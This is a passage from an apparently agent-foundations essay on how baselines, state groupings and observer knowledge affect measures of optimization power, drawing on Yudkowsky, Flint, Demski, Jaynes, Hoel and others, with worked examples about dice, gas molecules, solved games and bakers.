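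We could instead compare the outcome with that of a random action, as Demski does for the driver. This raises the same difficulty as the cubes, because "random" depends on how we describe the action. A driver who picks the angle of the steering wheel at random will tend to make different turns from one who picks the radius of the turn at random, so a wide road may be safe for one and not for the other. Even when the actions form a short list, we still have to decide whether "turn left slowly" and "turn left quickly" are two actions or one.

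A default action settles which part of the world to change. We keep the system, its surroundings and the starting conditions, and replace only the system's behavior. A cat with the goal of staying alive now gets a finite score, as long as a cat that did nothing would have some chance of surviving.

### Causal models

We can answer more of these questions with an explicit causal model, which lists the relevant variables and specifies how each one depends on others. To work out what would happen without the robot, we set the robot variable to "off", leave the initial mess as it was, and recalculate everything that comes later. The model also addresses Armstrong's worry about matching worlds, because the robot and the condition of the room are separate variables, so a room can be in the same condition whether the robot is on or off.

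We have to choose what to hold fixed, because the model doesn't determine it. Suppose the robot's owner has a flatmate who would tidy up a quarter of the time if the robot were off, but never needs to when it is on. If we let the flatmate respond, the room has about a 1 in 4 chance of being tidy without the robot, and the robot scores 2 bits. If we instead hold the flatmate's behaviour fixed as it actually was, with no tidying, the chance returns to 1 in 2,048 and the robot scores 11 bits.

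The two scores are compatible. The first compares the household with and without the robot, which is what the owner should use when deciding whether to buy one. The second compares nobody tidying with only the robot tidying. Filan's game of Go is similar, since he gets a poor score if we let the waiting master step in and a good one if we make the master stay out. A causal model lets us specify which comparison we mean.

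We also have to get the model right. One of the people discussing the robot suggested that we don't need imaginary worlds, because we can run a controlled experiment. We set up the same messy room twice, put the robot in one, and record what happens in both. With enough repetitions, this gives a probability that doesn't rest on indifference or anyone's guess. But someone still has to decide whether the control room contains no robot, a robot that is switched off, or one that moves at random, and whether the flatmate can come in.

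Experiments also need many repetitions to support high scores. If the control room is untidy in all of 1,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that its chance of being tidy is no more than about 0.3%, which gives the robot a score of at least 8.4 bits. To show a score of 20 bits this way, we would need about three million trials. For something that happened once, such as the evolution of eyes on Earth, we can't run the control and have to rely on the model.

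Another possibility is to compare a system with a simpler one that exists. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's questions proposed building a series of systems and measuring each against the results of the one before. We might compare this year's robot with last year's, and last year's with one that moves at random. If last year's robot matches this year's tidiness in one trial out of eight, the new robot scores 3 bits relative to the old one. The heat given off by the motors doesn't affect the score. The participant warned that the steps may not combine neatly. This year's robot may fold clothes, which the random robot would practically never do, so adding the 3 bits to last year's score may not give this year's score against the random robot.

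## Does the way states are grouped change the answer?

Before we can give outcomes a baseline probability, we have to decide which outcomes count as different. Suppose we want a six from a fair die and get it. The chance was 1/6, so the roll scores 2.58 bits. If we record only "six" or "not six" and give these two groups probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6, the roll still scores 2.58 bits. But if we give each group a probability of 1/2 because there are two of them, the roll scores 1 bit.

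### When grouping makes no difference

Coarse-graining leaves optimization power unchanged if it meets two conditions. The preference ordering must rank all the states in a cell equally, and each cell's probability must be the total baseline probability of the states in it. The cells that rank at least as high as the achieved one then contain exactly the fine-grained states that rank at least as high as the achieved state. If Q is the baseline on cells and c(x) is the cell that contains x, then

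$$Q(\{c' : c' \succeq c(x)\}) = P(\{y : y \succeq x\})$$

and both descriptions give the same score.

Treating "six" and "not six" as equally likely breaks the second condition. We break the first if the cells hide differences we care about. Suppose a higher number is always better, and we group the faces either into three pairs (1–2, 3–4 and 5–6) or into odd and even. This time, each cell's probability is the sum of its faces' probabilities.

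| Roll | Six faces | Three pairs | Even ranked above odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.26 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Grouping the faces into pairs lowers some scores and raises none, and a six no longer scores more than a five. Grouping them into odd and even distorts the ranking more. No ranking of these two cells can match the ranking of the faces, because six ranks above five and five ranks above four. If we rank even above odd anyway, a two scores more than a five.

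The second condition matters most when the cells differ greatly in size. Suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in the left half or the right half. We can count all 2<sup>100</sup> arrangements, or group them by the number of molecules on the left and count the 101 cells.

| Target | Arrangements equally likely | Numbers equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 on the left | 100 bits | 6.7 bits |
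| Between 45 and 55 on the left | 0.5 bits | 3.2 bits |

Flint claimed that the universe is at most a very weak optimizing system because disorder is such a large target. One reader of *The ground of optimization* disagreed, arguing that we should count large-scale states, since those are what we care about. Disorder then looks like a much smaller target, as an even spread of molecules does in the right-hand column. But we have a reason to prefer the left-hand column, which is that it matches how the molecules behave. If we leave them alone, between 45 and 55 of them will be on the left about 73% of the time, whereas the right-hand column implies 11%.

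### Bits that always end at zero

Flint's definition has no baseline, but the choice of states still affects it. He suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin of attraction. In bits, this is

$$D = \log_2 \frac{|B|}{|T|}$$

where |B| and |T| are the numbers of states in the basin and the target. If a marble can start at any of 1,024 positions in a dish and always rolls to the one at the bottom, D is 10 bits.

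A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that we can make this number as large as we like by adding dummy variables to the description and stipulating that they all return to zero after every step. With 20 dummy bits, the marble has 2<sup>30</sup> possible starting states and still only one final state, so D rises to 30 bits. Each dummy bit adds one bit of apparent optimization, although the marble rolls exactly as before.

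We might answer that writing extra digits in a notebook doesn't give the marble any more places to start. Flint counts only physical configurations, which rules out dummy variables that exist only on paper. But the commenter also described a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. The program scores 32 bits if the variable takes up 32 bits of memory, and 64 if it takes up 64. Those bits are physical, so Flint's restriction doesn't exclude them, yet clearing 64 hardly seems a greater achievement than clearing 32.

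Another answer is to leave the dummy bits out of the target. If the target is "marble at the bottom, whatever the dummy bits are", it contains 2<sup>20</sup> of the 2<sup>30</sup> states, and D is 10 bits again. This works for the same reason that grouping the faces of the die can leave its score unchanged. However, Flint infers the target from where the system goes, and the dummy bits all go to zero, so we need a separate reason to ignore them.

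The commenter suggested using Occam's razor to choose the state space. To do this, we would have to remove every variable that we don't need for predicting the things we are interested in. Subtracting the length of the description from the score wouldn't be enough, because an instruction to add a million dummy bits raises D by a million but takes only about 20 bits to state the number, plus a fixed amount for the rest. Removing unneeded variables eliminates the marble's dummy bits, but it doesn't help with the program, since the variable the program clears may be what we want to predict.

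The commenter also expected the result to depend on the observer's prior. He wanted any two observers to agree within a constant factor, much as the invariance theorem limits disagreements about description length, but thought this might be impossible. He also suggested considering how many other systems have the same target. That would help with the program, because programs that set a variable to zero are very easy to write.

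### The switch and the photon

A real computer can't simply make the old contents of its memory disappear. In classical mechanics, two different complete states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. If we start with 1,000 different complete states, we still have 1,000 different ones at any later time, so they can't all fit into a target with fewer than 1,000.

One reader concluded that no closed physical system satisfies Flint's definition, giving the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil and air. The grown mushroom looks like a special arrangement, but its growth increases the entropy of the whole box, so more microscopic states match the box's final condition than its initial one.

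Flint's proposal to judge a system only up to some time T doesn't answer this, because the number of states doesn't shrink over short periods either. His other proposal, an outside source of power, works better if the system can also get rid of heat. The marble in the dish has to lose heat too. It settles at the bottom because friction turns its motion into tiny movements of the molecules in the dish and the air. We can then infer less from the marble's position about where it started, but those molecules carry the missing information.

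Yudkowsky's switch, which determines whether the world survives, illustrates this. The following device is reversible because each of its four starting states leads to a different final state.

| Switch before | Photon before | Switch after | Photon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Absent | Safe | Present |
| Safe | Absent | Safe | Absent |
| Unsafe | Present | Unsafe | Present |
| Safe | Present | Unsafe | Absent |

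Suppose there is no photon at the start and the switch is equally likely to be in either position. Only the first two rows apply, so the switch always ends up safe. This counts as 1 bit of optimization if we ignore the photon and use the original odds as the baseline. But the switch and photon together still have two equally likely states, because the uncertainty has moved to the photon, which is now present half the time.

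If someone's target were the complete state "switch safe, photon absent", the device would achieve nothing, because the probability of that state is 1/2 both before and after the device runs. No other reversible device could do better from this start, since none can send both starting states to the same final state.

The device also depends on the photon being absent at the start. If all four starting states were equally likely, the switch would end up safe only half the time. If we instead know that the switch starts safe but not whether a photon is present, only the second and fourth rows apply. The photon is then always absent at the end, and the switch is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. So the same device can remove uncertainty from the switch or from the photon. The starting conditions, not our interests, determine which it does, although we need a preference ordering to say that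 one result is better.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky concludes that the second law of thermodynamics would stop us from ever optimizing if we cared about every microscopic detail. The preference ordering in his measure can justify ignoring the photon, but ignoring it under Flint's definition requires another reason.

### Is entropy subjective?

Physicists also choose how to group states when they define entropy. Because phase-space volume is conserved, an isolated system's entropy would never rise if we tracked every detail. It rises only when we describe the system by a few variables, such as its temperature and pressure.

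*Jaynes on Entropy* treats entropy as a property of a description. It is a constant times the logarithm of the phase-space volume of all the states that fit the description. A machine can reliably turn any state that fits description A into one that fits description B only if the states that fit B take up at least as much volume as those that fit A. Otherwise there wouldn't be room for all the results. On this view, the second law is as much a rule of inference as a law of physics. Jaynes himself argued in 1965 that a system's entropy depends on which experiments we choose to perform on it.

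In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore object to treating entropy as just a measure of our ignorance. Increasing entropy drives many physical processes, they say, and these happen whether or not anyone is watching. If entropy only measured ignorance, an ice cube would melt "when I become sufficiently ignorant of it".

This is a good objection to the idea that ignorance makes things happen, but the argument about volume doesn't rely on that idea. According to that argument, an ice cube in a warm room melts because far more microscopic states fit "puddle in a slightly cooler room" than fit "ice cube in a warm room". That comparison holds whoever makes it, but we still need a reason to describe the room in those terms.

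In a later essay, Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can yet tell apart. One kind fills the left half of a container and the other fills the right. When a chemist removes the partition between them, she detects no change, so she says the entropy is the same. Later, someone discovers a substance that dissolves only one kind of argon. A chemist who uses it would say that mixing equal amounts of the two gases raised the entropy by one bit per molecule. She would also know how to get useful work from the mixing, up to about 1,700 joules per mole at room temperature.

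Both chemists are right about what they can do with their own equipment. Entropy here is relative to a set of variables, but once we choose the variables, the amount of available work is a matter of fact. This is the relational reading of observer-relativity, applied to entropy instead of optimization.

Shalizi and Moore don't think entropy is purely objective either. If it were, we would have to use a single level of description, but physicists successfully use several. For example, they can describe a fluid by its overall averages or by the density in each small region. Shalizi and Moore propose that a good description depends partly on what we observe and partly on how the system behaves.

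### Cells that predict their own future

For optimization too, it would help if a system's behaviour favoured one way of grouping its states. A commenter on Flint's essay suspected that we call something an optimizer mainly when its target feels like a natural category, and that this feeling depends on what we have seen before. He added that people build things around the categories they find natural, which makes those categories seem natural to others.

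Shalizi and Moore start with the variables that an observer can measure and is interested in. Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room cools to 18 degrees and off when it warms to 20. If we record only the temperature, we can't predict from a reading of 19 whether the room will get warmer or cooler unless we also know whether it was last at 18 or at 20. We can split the cell "19 degrees" into "19 and warming" and "19 and cooling", and keep splitting cells in this way until knowing the past adds nothing to what we can predict from the present cell. A process with this property is called *Markovian*.

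More formally, two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything we might observe in the future. Grouping histories into causal states makes the fewest distinctions of any grouping that predicts our observations as well as possible. This grouping is essentially unique once we have chosen what to observe. We have to choose, because otherwise we could put every state in a single cell and correctly predict that the system will stay in it.

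This is a precise way to apply Occam's razor and remove the marble's dummy bits. Two histories that differ only in bits about to return to zero have the same future, so they belong to the same causal state.

The same rule can also remove the optimization. Suppose we look at the marble once a minute, and it always reaches the bottom within a minute. All 1,024 starting positions now have the same future, so they belong to one causal state, and the 10 bits disappear. If we look ten times a second, the positions lead to different futures and remain separate. Keeping every distinction we originally observed would avoid this, but it would also keep any dummy bits we had observed. An optimizing system makes different starting points lead to the same result, so a grouping based only on the future tends to discard the differences we want to count.

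Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for every grouping that is self-contained, instead of starting from one observer's variables. They compare these groupings to software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the details of the transistors. A grouping is *informationally closed* if knowing the fine-grained past wouldn't help us predict its future any better than knowing its own past does:

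$$I(Z_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}})$$

X is the fine-grained process, Z is the grouped one, and I is *mutual information*, the number of bits we learn about one thing from knowing another.

In the box of gas, for example, suppose that a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other side at each step. If 30 molecules are on the left, there is a 70% chance of 31 after the next step, whichever 30 they are. The number on the left is therefore closed, and we can predict it without following individual molecules.

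But a system can have many closed groupings. Rosas and colleagues consider someone wandering at random around a network whose nodes form communities, with stronger links within communities than between them. If two communities have 10 nodes each and three have 20, we can record the exact node, the community, or only whether the community is small or large. All three descriptions are closed. If the baseline makes all 80 nodes equally likely, reaching a particular node scores 6.3 bits, reaching a particular small community scores 3 bits, and reaching either small community scores 2 bits. Closure gives us no reason to prefer one of these targets.

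Some closed groupings are also useless. A single cell containing every state is closed, and so is a part of the system that produces only random noise. Rosas and colleagues deal with these by comparing the computations that each grouping carries out. Noise involves no more computation than the single cell does, so they count the two as equivalent. They also count two exact copies of a process as one. This shortens the list of candidates but doesn't determine which of the remaining groupings a target should be about.

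A closed grouping helps most when it also comes close to identifying the target. Rosas and colleagues discuss a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which artificial neurons are either on or off. The network stores several patterns in the connections between neurons and tends to settle into a stored pattern when it starts from a similar one. A network of 100 neurons has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, but if it stores five patterns, we can predict how closely it will match each one from five numbers, which measure how closely it matches each one now. This is a good reason to describe its target as "match a stored pattern" rather than in terms of something like every seventh neuron.

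But we can't require every target to be closed. The switch in the four-state device isn't closed, because we need to know whether a photon is present to predict whether it will end up safe. If we accepted only closed groupings, we would have to reject the variable that determines whether the world survives, unless we assumed that no photon was present at the start.

### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed a way to rank groupings instead of only accepting or rejecting them. His measure, *effective information*, is the number of bits a system's current state provides about its next state when the current state is set at random, with each state equally likely. *Causal emergence* occurs when effective information is higher for the groups than for the fine-grained states.

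Suppose a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and once in the eighth, it stays there. Its effective information is 0.54 bits. If we group the first seven states into one cell and leave the eighth in its own, the system always stays in the cell it starts in. The effective information is now 1 bit, so by this measure the grouped description is better.

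This resembles the die example. The system is put in the eighth state one time in eight if we choose evenly among the eight states, but half the time if we choose evenly between the two cells. If we give the cells their inherited probabilities of 7/8 and 1/8, the effective information goes back to 0.54 bits. The whole gain in this example comes from putting a new uniform distribution on the cells.

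Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee made a related criticism in 2022, arguing that the problems with Hoel's account come partly from a uniform distribution that has nothing to do with the system itself. One could defend the distribution as a measure of control, since someone who can put the system in either cell has two equal options, but that doesn't make it a suitable baseline for what would happen without optimization.

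*Emergence* (2025), a review, also notes that we have to choose a method of grouping before we can apply Hoel's theory. The review describes a study of protein interaction networks in more than 1,800 species, which generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. This suggests that the measure can detect a real biological difference, but it doesn't show that an organism's targets are best described at the level with the highest score.

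Hoel revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which divides a system's causal workings among several levels instead of looking for a single best one. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends this approach to the whole hierarchy of possible groupings. The revision seems more realistic, since a computer's circuits and its software can both affect what it does. But if several levels matter, the theory is less useful for choosing which level to use for a target.

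### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on agent foundations, ask which variables different observers would have to share. Suppose we roll a die 1,000 times without knowing whether it is fair. Once we know the die's bias, seeing some of the rolls doesn't help us predict the others. We can also estimate the bias closely from any few hundred rolls, so no particular roll is essential. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a *natural latent*.

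They prove that natural latents can be translated between observers. Suppose two people make the same predictions about the rolls but describe the die differently. One uses a natural latent, in this case the die's bias, and the other uses any variable that also makes the rolls independent of one another. We can then work out the bias from the second person's variable, at least approximately, even if that person calls it something else.

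This is a stronger reason to expect agreement than the feeling that a category is natural. However, the proof assumes that both observers assign the same probabilities to the rolls and divide the world into the same parts. Each part reveals the bias if it is a batch of several hundred rolls, but very little if it is a single roll.

A natural latent also need not be something that anyone wants to control. The bias of the die is a natural latent, but whether the last roll is a six isn't, because we can't work that out from the other 999 rolls. A gambler who has bet on the last roll still has good reason to rank outcomes by it.

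## Would an observer who could predict everything see any optimization?

We often recognize that someone has a goal because we can predict where they will end up better than how they will get there. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport. He can predict that they will arrive, but not which turns his friend will take. An astronomer predicts where a planet will be by working forward from where it is now, but Yudkowsky doesn't need to know where in the city the drive begins. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

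Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He guesses the same next move for Kasparov as for a weaker grandmaster, because he can only look for the best move himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only who he expects to win.

For example, suppose the drive has two junctions, and the friend has to turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. The passenger thinks both orders are equally likely, so each turn is a 50–50 guess, yet he is certain they will arrive. If he thought the turns were independent, he would expect to arrive only half the time. Because he knows the friend's goal, he knows the second turn will be the opposite of the first.

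Unpredictable steps and a predictable result aren't enough to show a goal, however. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that we can't predict any single toss of a fair coin but can be confident that many tosses will be close to half heads. Yudkowsky's formula assigns almost no optimization to this result, because it is also likely under the baseline. If the target is between 450 and 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, a fair coin hits it about 99.9% of the time and scores 0.002 bits.

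Another commenter, on *Belief in Intelligence*, thought there was nothing mysterious about the drive, since every control system works this way. We know exactly how a thermostat works and can predict the temperature of the room tomorrow, but we can't say when the heating will turn on, because we don't know what the weather will be or how many people will be in the room. To predict every step, we would need to know everything that will disturb the system as well as its mechanism.

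### Knowing where the program will land

An observer who knew all of that, like the sufficiently powerful mind Yudkowsky imagines in *Measuring Optimization Power*, could predict the turns as well as the arrival. Garrett Baker complained in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. He thought that learning more about an agent's inner workings shouldn't make its results less optimized, and that an optimization algorithm should still count as one even if its programmer understands where it will end up.

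The first reply was that the measure is conditional on there being no optimizer, so learning that there is one doesn't change its value. A passenger who has taken the same trip ten times is no longer surprised to reach the airport, but a car turning at random would be just as unlikely to get there as before.

Another commenter objected that with complete information, we would know that the room-tidying robot tidies the room, and there would be no other possibility to compare this with. The person who had proposed the robot example answered that its 11 bits measure the difference between the actual world and one without the robot, so learning more can also raise the score. If we lower the chance that the room would have been tidy without the robot from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 4,096, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to 12.

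An observer who knows everything, though, can work out exactly what would have happened in this room without the robot. If the room would have stayed untidy, the baseline probability of a tidy room is 0 and the robot's score is infinite. If the flatmate would have tidied it, the probability is 1 and the score is 0. Baker's conclusion therefore doesn't follow, since some systems still count as optimizers, but we can no longer use the measure to say how much they optimize.

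The observer can recover a finite score by considering more than one room. If it predicts what would happen without the robot in 2,048 different messy rooms, and only one would end up tidy, the robot scores 11 bits again. The probability is now a frequency and doesn't express anyone's uncertainty. Someone still has to choose which rooms to include, but two observers who include the same rooms will get the same score, whatever else they know. The score is therefore observer-relative on the relational reading, not the knowledge reading.

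### A game with a known winning strategy

Solved games are a useful test of these replies, because anyone can learn how the winner will play. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader felt that finding the highest of many peaks takes more optimization than climbing a single hill, even if both peaks are equally small targets. Yudkowsky thought this confused optimization with effort. He mentioned a program that plays provably correct checkers, and argued that if a problem stopped requiring optimization once somebody had an easy method for it, checkers would now require none. Other readers agreed that this would be absurd, and one said it would be odd to call something an optimization problem only while we lack the solution.

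We can check the numbers with a simpler game. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player can always win by leaving a multiple of four. She starts by taking one stone, and then, whenever her opponent takes n stones, she takes 4 − n.

Suppose her opponent also knows the strategy, and takes one stone whenever he is in a losing position. If she moved at random, she would have to pick the one right move out of three six times, because after any mistake he could use the strategy against her. Her chance of winning would be 1 in 729, so winning scores 9.5 bits.

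The conditional reply passes this test. A spectator who knows the strategy expects her to win and a newcomer doesn't, but both can calculate that random play would win once in 729 games. It helps that we know whose moves to replace with random ones. Demski argued that we don't always know this.

The reply that optimization is just a system's state moving up an ordering works only if we choose the ordering carefully. Suppose we rank positions by whether the first player can force a win. Someone who has solved the game gives the top rank to the opening pile of 21, so the first player can never move up the ordering and can only avoid moving down. More generally, the prospects can't improve for an observer who is already certain of the result. We have to rank positions by something like who took the last stone, which isn't settled until the game ends.

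One proposal uses the Kolmogorov complexity of the system's state instead of probabilities. This measure doesn't depend on what an observer knows, but it gives the wrong answer here. "No stones left, first player won" is about as simple as "no stones left, second player won", so the measure credits the winner with no more optimization than the loser. The commenter who suggested it was still working on the mathematics, and a later version might include an ordering of outcomes.

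The commenter who raised the coin tosses suggested using Kolmogorov complexity differently, to estimate the complexity of the optimizer's algorithm. That doesn't work either, because "leave a multiple of four" is an extremely simple rule that always wins from this position. The conditional reply is the only one of these that gives the perfect player a high score without further changes.

### Physicists from Mars

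Philosophers had an earlier version of this dispute, over beliefs and desires. Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that Martians who knew far more physics than we do might see us much as engineers see thermostats. They could predict everything we do from the movements of our particles, without assuming that we want anything. If so, our wants may seem to exist only for less capable observers.

Dennett answered in *True Believers* (1981) that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But he could have placed the same order through countless other movements and sounds, with the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't notice this would miss a real pattern.

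One might object that good enough physicists would notice this pattern. They could calculate what would happen if the broker used a different telephone or had a sore throat, and would find that the order went through each time. That leaves the question of whether the pattern is real *for them*, given that it saves them no work.

Suppose a Martian simulates the drive to the airport a thousand times, with different roads closed each time. The turns vary, but the car always reaches the airport. The statement "the airport every time" is much shorter than a list of a thousand destinations, even if the Martian produced the list without effort. By Dennett's criterion for real patterns, the pattern is therefore real for the Martian too.

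Fernandez's test gives a different result, because it depends on which way of predicting a system is most efficient. If calculation takes no effort, no method is more efficient than another, and the Martian has no reason to call the driver an optimizer. Dennett's criterion seems better suited to optimization, because the driver would still have found another route if a road had been closed, however easy that was to predict.

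A commenter on *Vingean Agency* made a similar point with a helium balloon. We usually explain why it rises by comparing the density of helium with that of air. With enough resources, we could also predict that it rises by following every molecule and adding up the forces on the balloon. The commenter didn't see why this would be a problem for the idea of density.

### Agents that know more than we do

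In that essay, published in 2022, Demski describes a kind of agency that disappears when the observer knows enough. He names it after Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting anyone smarter than yourself. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't predict her actions, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. Bob therefore understands Alice almost entirely through what she wants.

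Bob has little need to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. If he later understands the world better than she does, or can calculate more, he may be able to predict her turn from her mistakes and habits, in which case her Vingean agency disappears.

Demski thinks of this as a spectrum. At one end, Alice knows everything Bob knows and more, and at the other, her behaviour is so simple that Bob can predict all of it. Demski suggests that Yudkowsky's optimization power arguably formalizes the first end, while Flint's definition belongs at the other, where we know the whole system and can predict its path. A perfect predictor would therefore see no Vingean agency, but it could still check whether a system reaches a small target from many starting points and recovers from perturbations.

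The same person can also occupy more than one position on the spectrum. Demski already understands how ants find the food in his house, so they have hardly any Vingean agency from his perspective. But it usually takes less thought to assume that the ants will find the food than to think through how they will do it. He thinks all agency may be Vingean agency from some perspective.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) also accepts relativity to an observer. It treats describing a system in terms of goals and beliefs as optional, and tries to work out mathematically how such a description relates to others of the same behaviour. An optional description need not be arbitrary, though. We don't have to describe the stones player as trying to win, but if we do, we make a prediction about her next game that could be wrong.

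Demski extended his account in 2023 with the idea of *endorsement*. Roughly, Alice endorses Bob as optimizing for some goal if, once she learned what he had chosen, she would choose the same thing for the sake of that goal. The passenger endorses his friend in this way. Before a junction he has no opinion about which way is best, but if his friend turns left, he concludes that left is the way to the airport. He can use his actual beliefs and doesn't have to imagine the friend driving at random.

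Endorsement does better than surprise on the solved game. Someone who knows the winning strategy isn't surprised when the first player leaves 16 stones, but would still make the same move in her place. So a perfect predictor can endorse a perfect player, but not a very good player who occasionally makes mistakes, because it would know which moves were mistakes and wouldn't copy them.

A commenter made the related objection that children are clearly agents even though an adult does almost everything better. Demski replied that children surprise him often enough to count, and that we can also judge them relative to an observer with less time, memory or data. This seems reasonable for children, but it means we can make more things count as agents by choosing a weaker observer.

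Endorsement is also yes or no, but optimization comes in degrees. Demski hoped to rank agents by asking whether Alice would still follow one of them after learning what another had chosen. Another commenter found a counterexample in which two advisers look at a hidden coin and report how it landed. The first is wrong a quarter of the time and the second one time in a hundred. A third adviser knows nothing about the coin and reports only whether the second is wrong.

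We would follow the second adviser over the first, and the first over the third, whose report alone tells us nothing about the coin. But we wouldn't always follow the second after hearing from the third, because when the third says that the second is wrong, we should bet against the second. The comparisons therefore don't produce a consistent ranking, and endorsement can't yet replace a measure in bits.

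### Knowing more and calculating more

Bob can catch up with Alice by learning facts or by getting better at calculation, and these have different effects. Suppose a safe opens with a code that someone has written on paper and locked in a drawer. No amount of calculation will reveal the code to an observer who hasn't seen the paper. Now suppose a second safe has a 600-digit number printed on its door, the product of two 300-digit primes, and its code is the smaller prime. Everyone who reads the door has all the information they need, but as far as anyone knows, no existing computer could work out the code in a reasonable time.

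If a machine opens the second safe on its first attempt, an ordinary observer will be astonished, because there are so many 300-digit primes that guessing the right one scores nearly 1,000 bits. An observer who could calculate without limit would know the code at once and wouldn't be surprised. The two observers still agree on the score if both use random guesses as their baseline. They disagree only if each uses their own prediction of an unoptimized attempt, since the observer with unlimited computation might regard entering the code as the obvious thing to do.

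Ordinary information theory ignores this difference, because it assumes that an observer immediately sees everything that follows from the data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer to a set V of allowed prediction methods. The usable information that X gives about Y is then

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

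where H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the average number of bits that the best method in V needs to describe Y without seeing X, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the average it needs after seeing X. For the second safe, X is the number on the door and Y is the code. If V contains every possible method, the door gives nearly 1,000 bits about the code. If V contains only methods that run quickly, it gives almost none. Someone who spent centuries factoring the number and then published the answer would increase the usable information without observing anything new. In ordinary information theory, processing data can never add information.

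Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, looking for the shortest description of data that an observer can use within a time limit. One part is a program that captures the structure of the data, and they call its length *epiplexity*. The other part lists what the program fails to predict. A good pseudorandom number generator has a short program, but an observer who can't recover its starting value in time has to treat nearly all its output as noise. They also show that an observer with limited time may need a more complicated program to describe the data than the one that produced it.

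Neither paper defines optimization power, but both help explain why goals are useful to observers like us. A chess program that searches very deeply may have short source code, and an observer with unlimited time can predict its moves from that code alone. An observer with a few seconds per move can't run the search, and may do better with a longer description that includes the aim of checkmate and rules of thumb about how strong players pursue it. This time limit also bears on Orseau and colleagues' problem that any agent can be described as a device with a planner inside, because the observer may not have time to run the planner.

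A commenter on *Vingean Agency* described a definition of agency that accounts for the computation required. Under this definition, the same system can look like an agent to an observer with little computing power but not to one with a lot. The commenter added that lacking knowledge is different from lacking computing power, since even an arbitrarily intelligent AI would struggle to infer some facts about the world if it had received no information from outside. Bob may therefore need to keep track of Alice's beliefs even if she can calculate far better than he can, because he may have seen something she hasn't.

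For a given time limit, how well the best method can predict a system is a matter of fact, but we have to choose the limit. With a second per move, we may only be able to say that the chess program will probably win, whereas with as much time as the program itself takes, we can run a copy and get each move as soon as the program produces it.

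## What do these choices do to existing measures of optimization?

Several people have proposed alternatives to Yudkowsky's optimization power, and these can rank two systems differently from the way it does. Suppose a loaf of bread can turn out ruined, edible or excellent, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The baseline is a novice whose loaves are equally likely to be any of the three. A careful baker always makes an edible loaf. An erratic baker makes an excellent loaf half the time and a ruined one the other half.

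By Yudkowsky's formula, an edible loaf scores 0.58 bits, an excellent one 1.58 and a ruined one 0. The careful baker averages 0.58 bits and the erratic baker 0.79. But the erratic baker's loaves have an average utility of 2, which is lower than the careful baker's 3 and even the novice's 2.33. The formula uses only the ordering of outcomes, so the score doesn't reflect that an edible loaf is nearly as good as an excellent one. The novice also averages 0.72 bits, despite matching the baseline exactly.

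One advantage of using only the ordering is that we don't have to say how much better one loaf is than another. We could change the utilities to 0, 27 and 64 and every score would stay the same. Scores can change, however, if two utilities become equal. Raising the utility of an edible loaf from 3 to 3.99 has no effect, but raising it to 4 cuts the score of an excellent loaf from 1.58 bits to 0.58, because two-thirds of the novice's loaves are now as good.

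We also have to decide whether to add up scores or average them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states. It scores 3 bits after one run and a total of 6 bits after two, though it is no better at solving puzzles. The reader suggested using the expected score for a single run. That requires knowing how often the machine succeeds, and three unlucky runs can make a very reliable machine look mediocre.

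One measure includes utilities by taking the share of the baseline's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Excellent loaves provide 4/7 of the novice's utility, so an excellent loaf scores 0.81 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects this measure because it depends on the worst outcome, and claims that adding a terrible outcome with no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low. In fact, adding such an outcome raises the score. An impossible loaf with a utility of −1,000 raises it to 1.58 bits, though it can never exceed Yudkowsky's score. The objection to depending on the worst outcome is still fair, because a loaf that nobody could bake shouldn't nearly double the score.

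### Wentworth's code

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth treats optimizing as making the world shorter to describe in a particular code. The code has short descriptions for good states and long ones for bad states, so turning a pile of timber into a house saves bits. To build the code from a utility function u, we choose a positive number α and give each state x the probability

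$$M(x) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An efficient code for M then uses this many bits to describe x:

$$-\log_2 M(x) = \log_2 Z - \alpha\,u(x)$$

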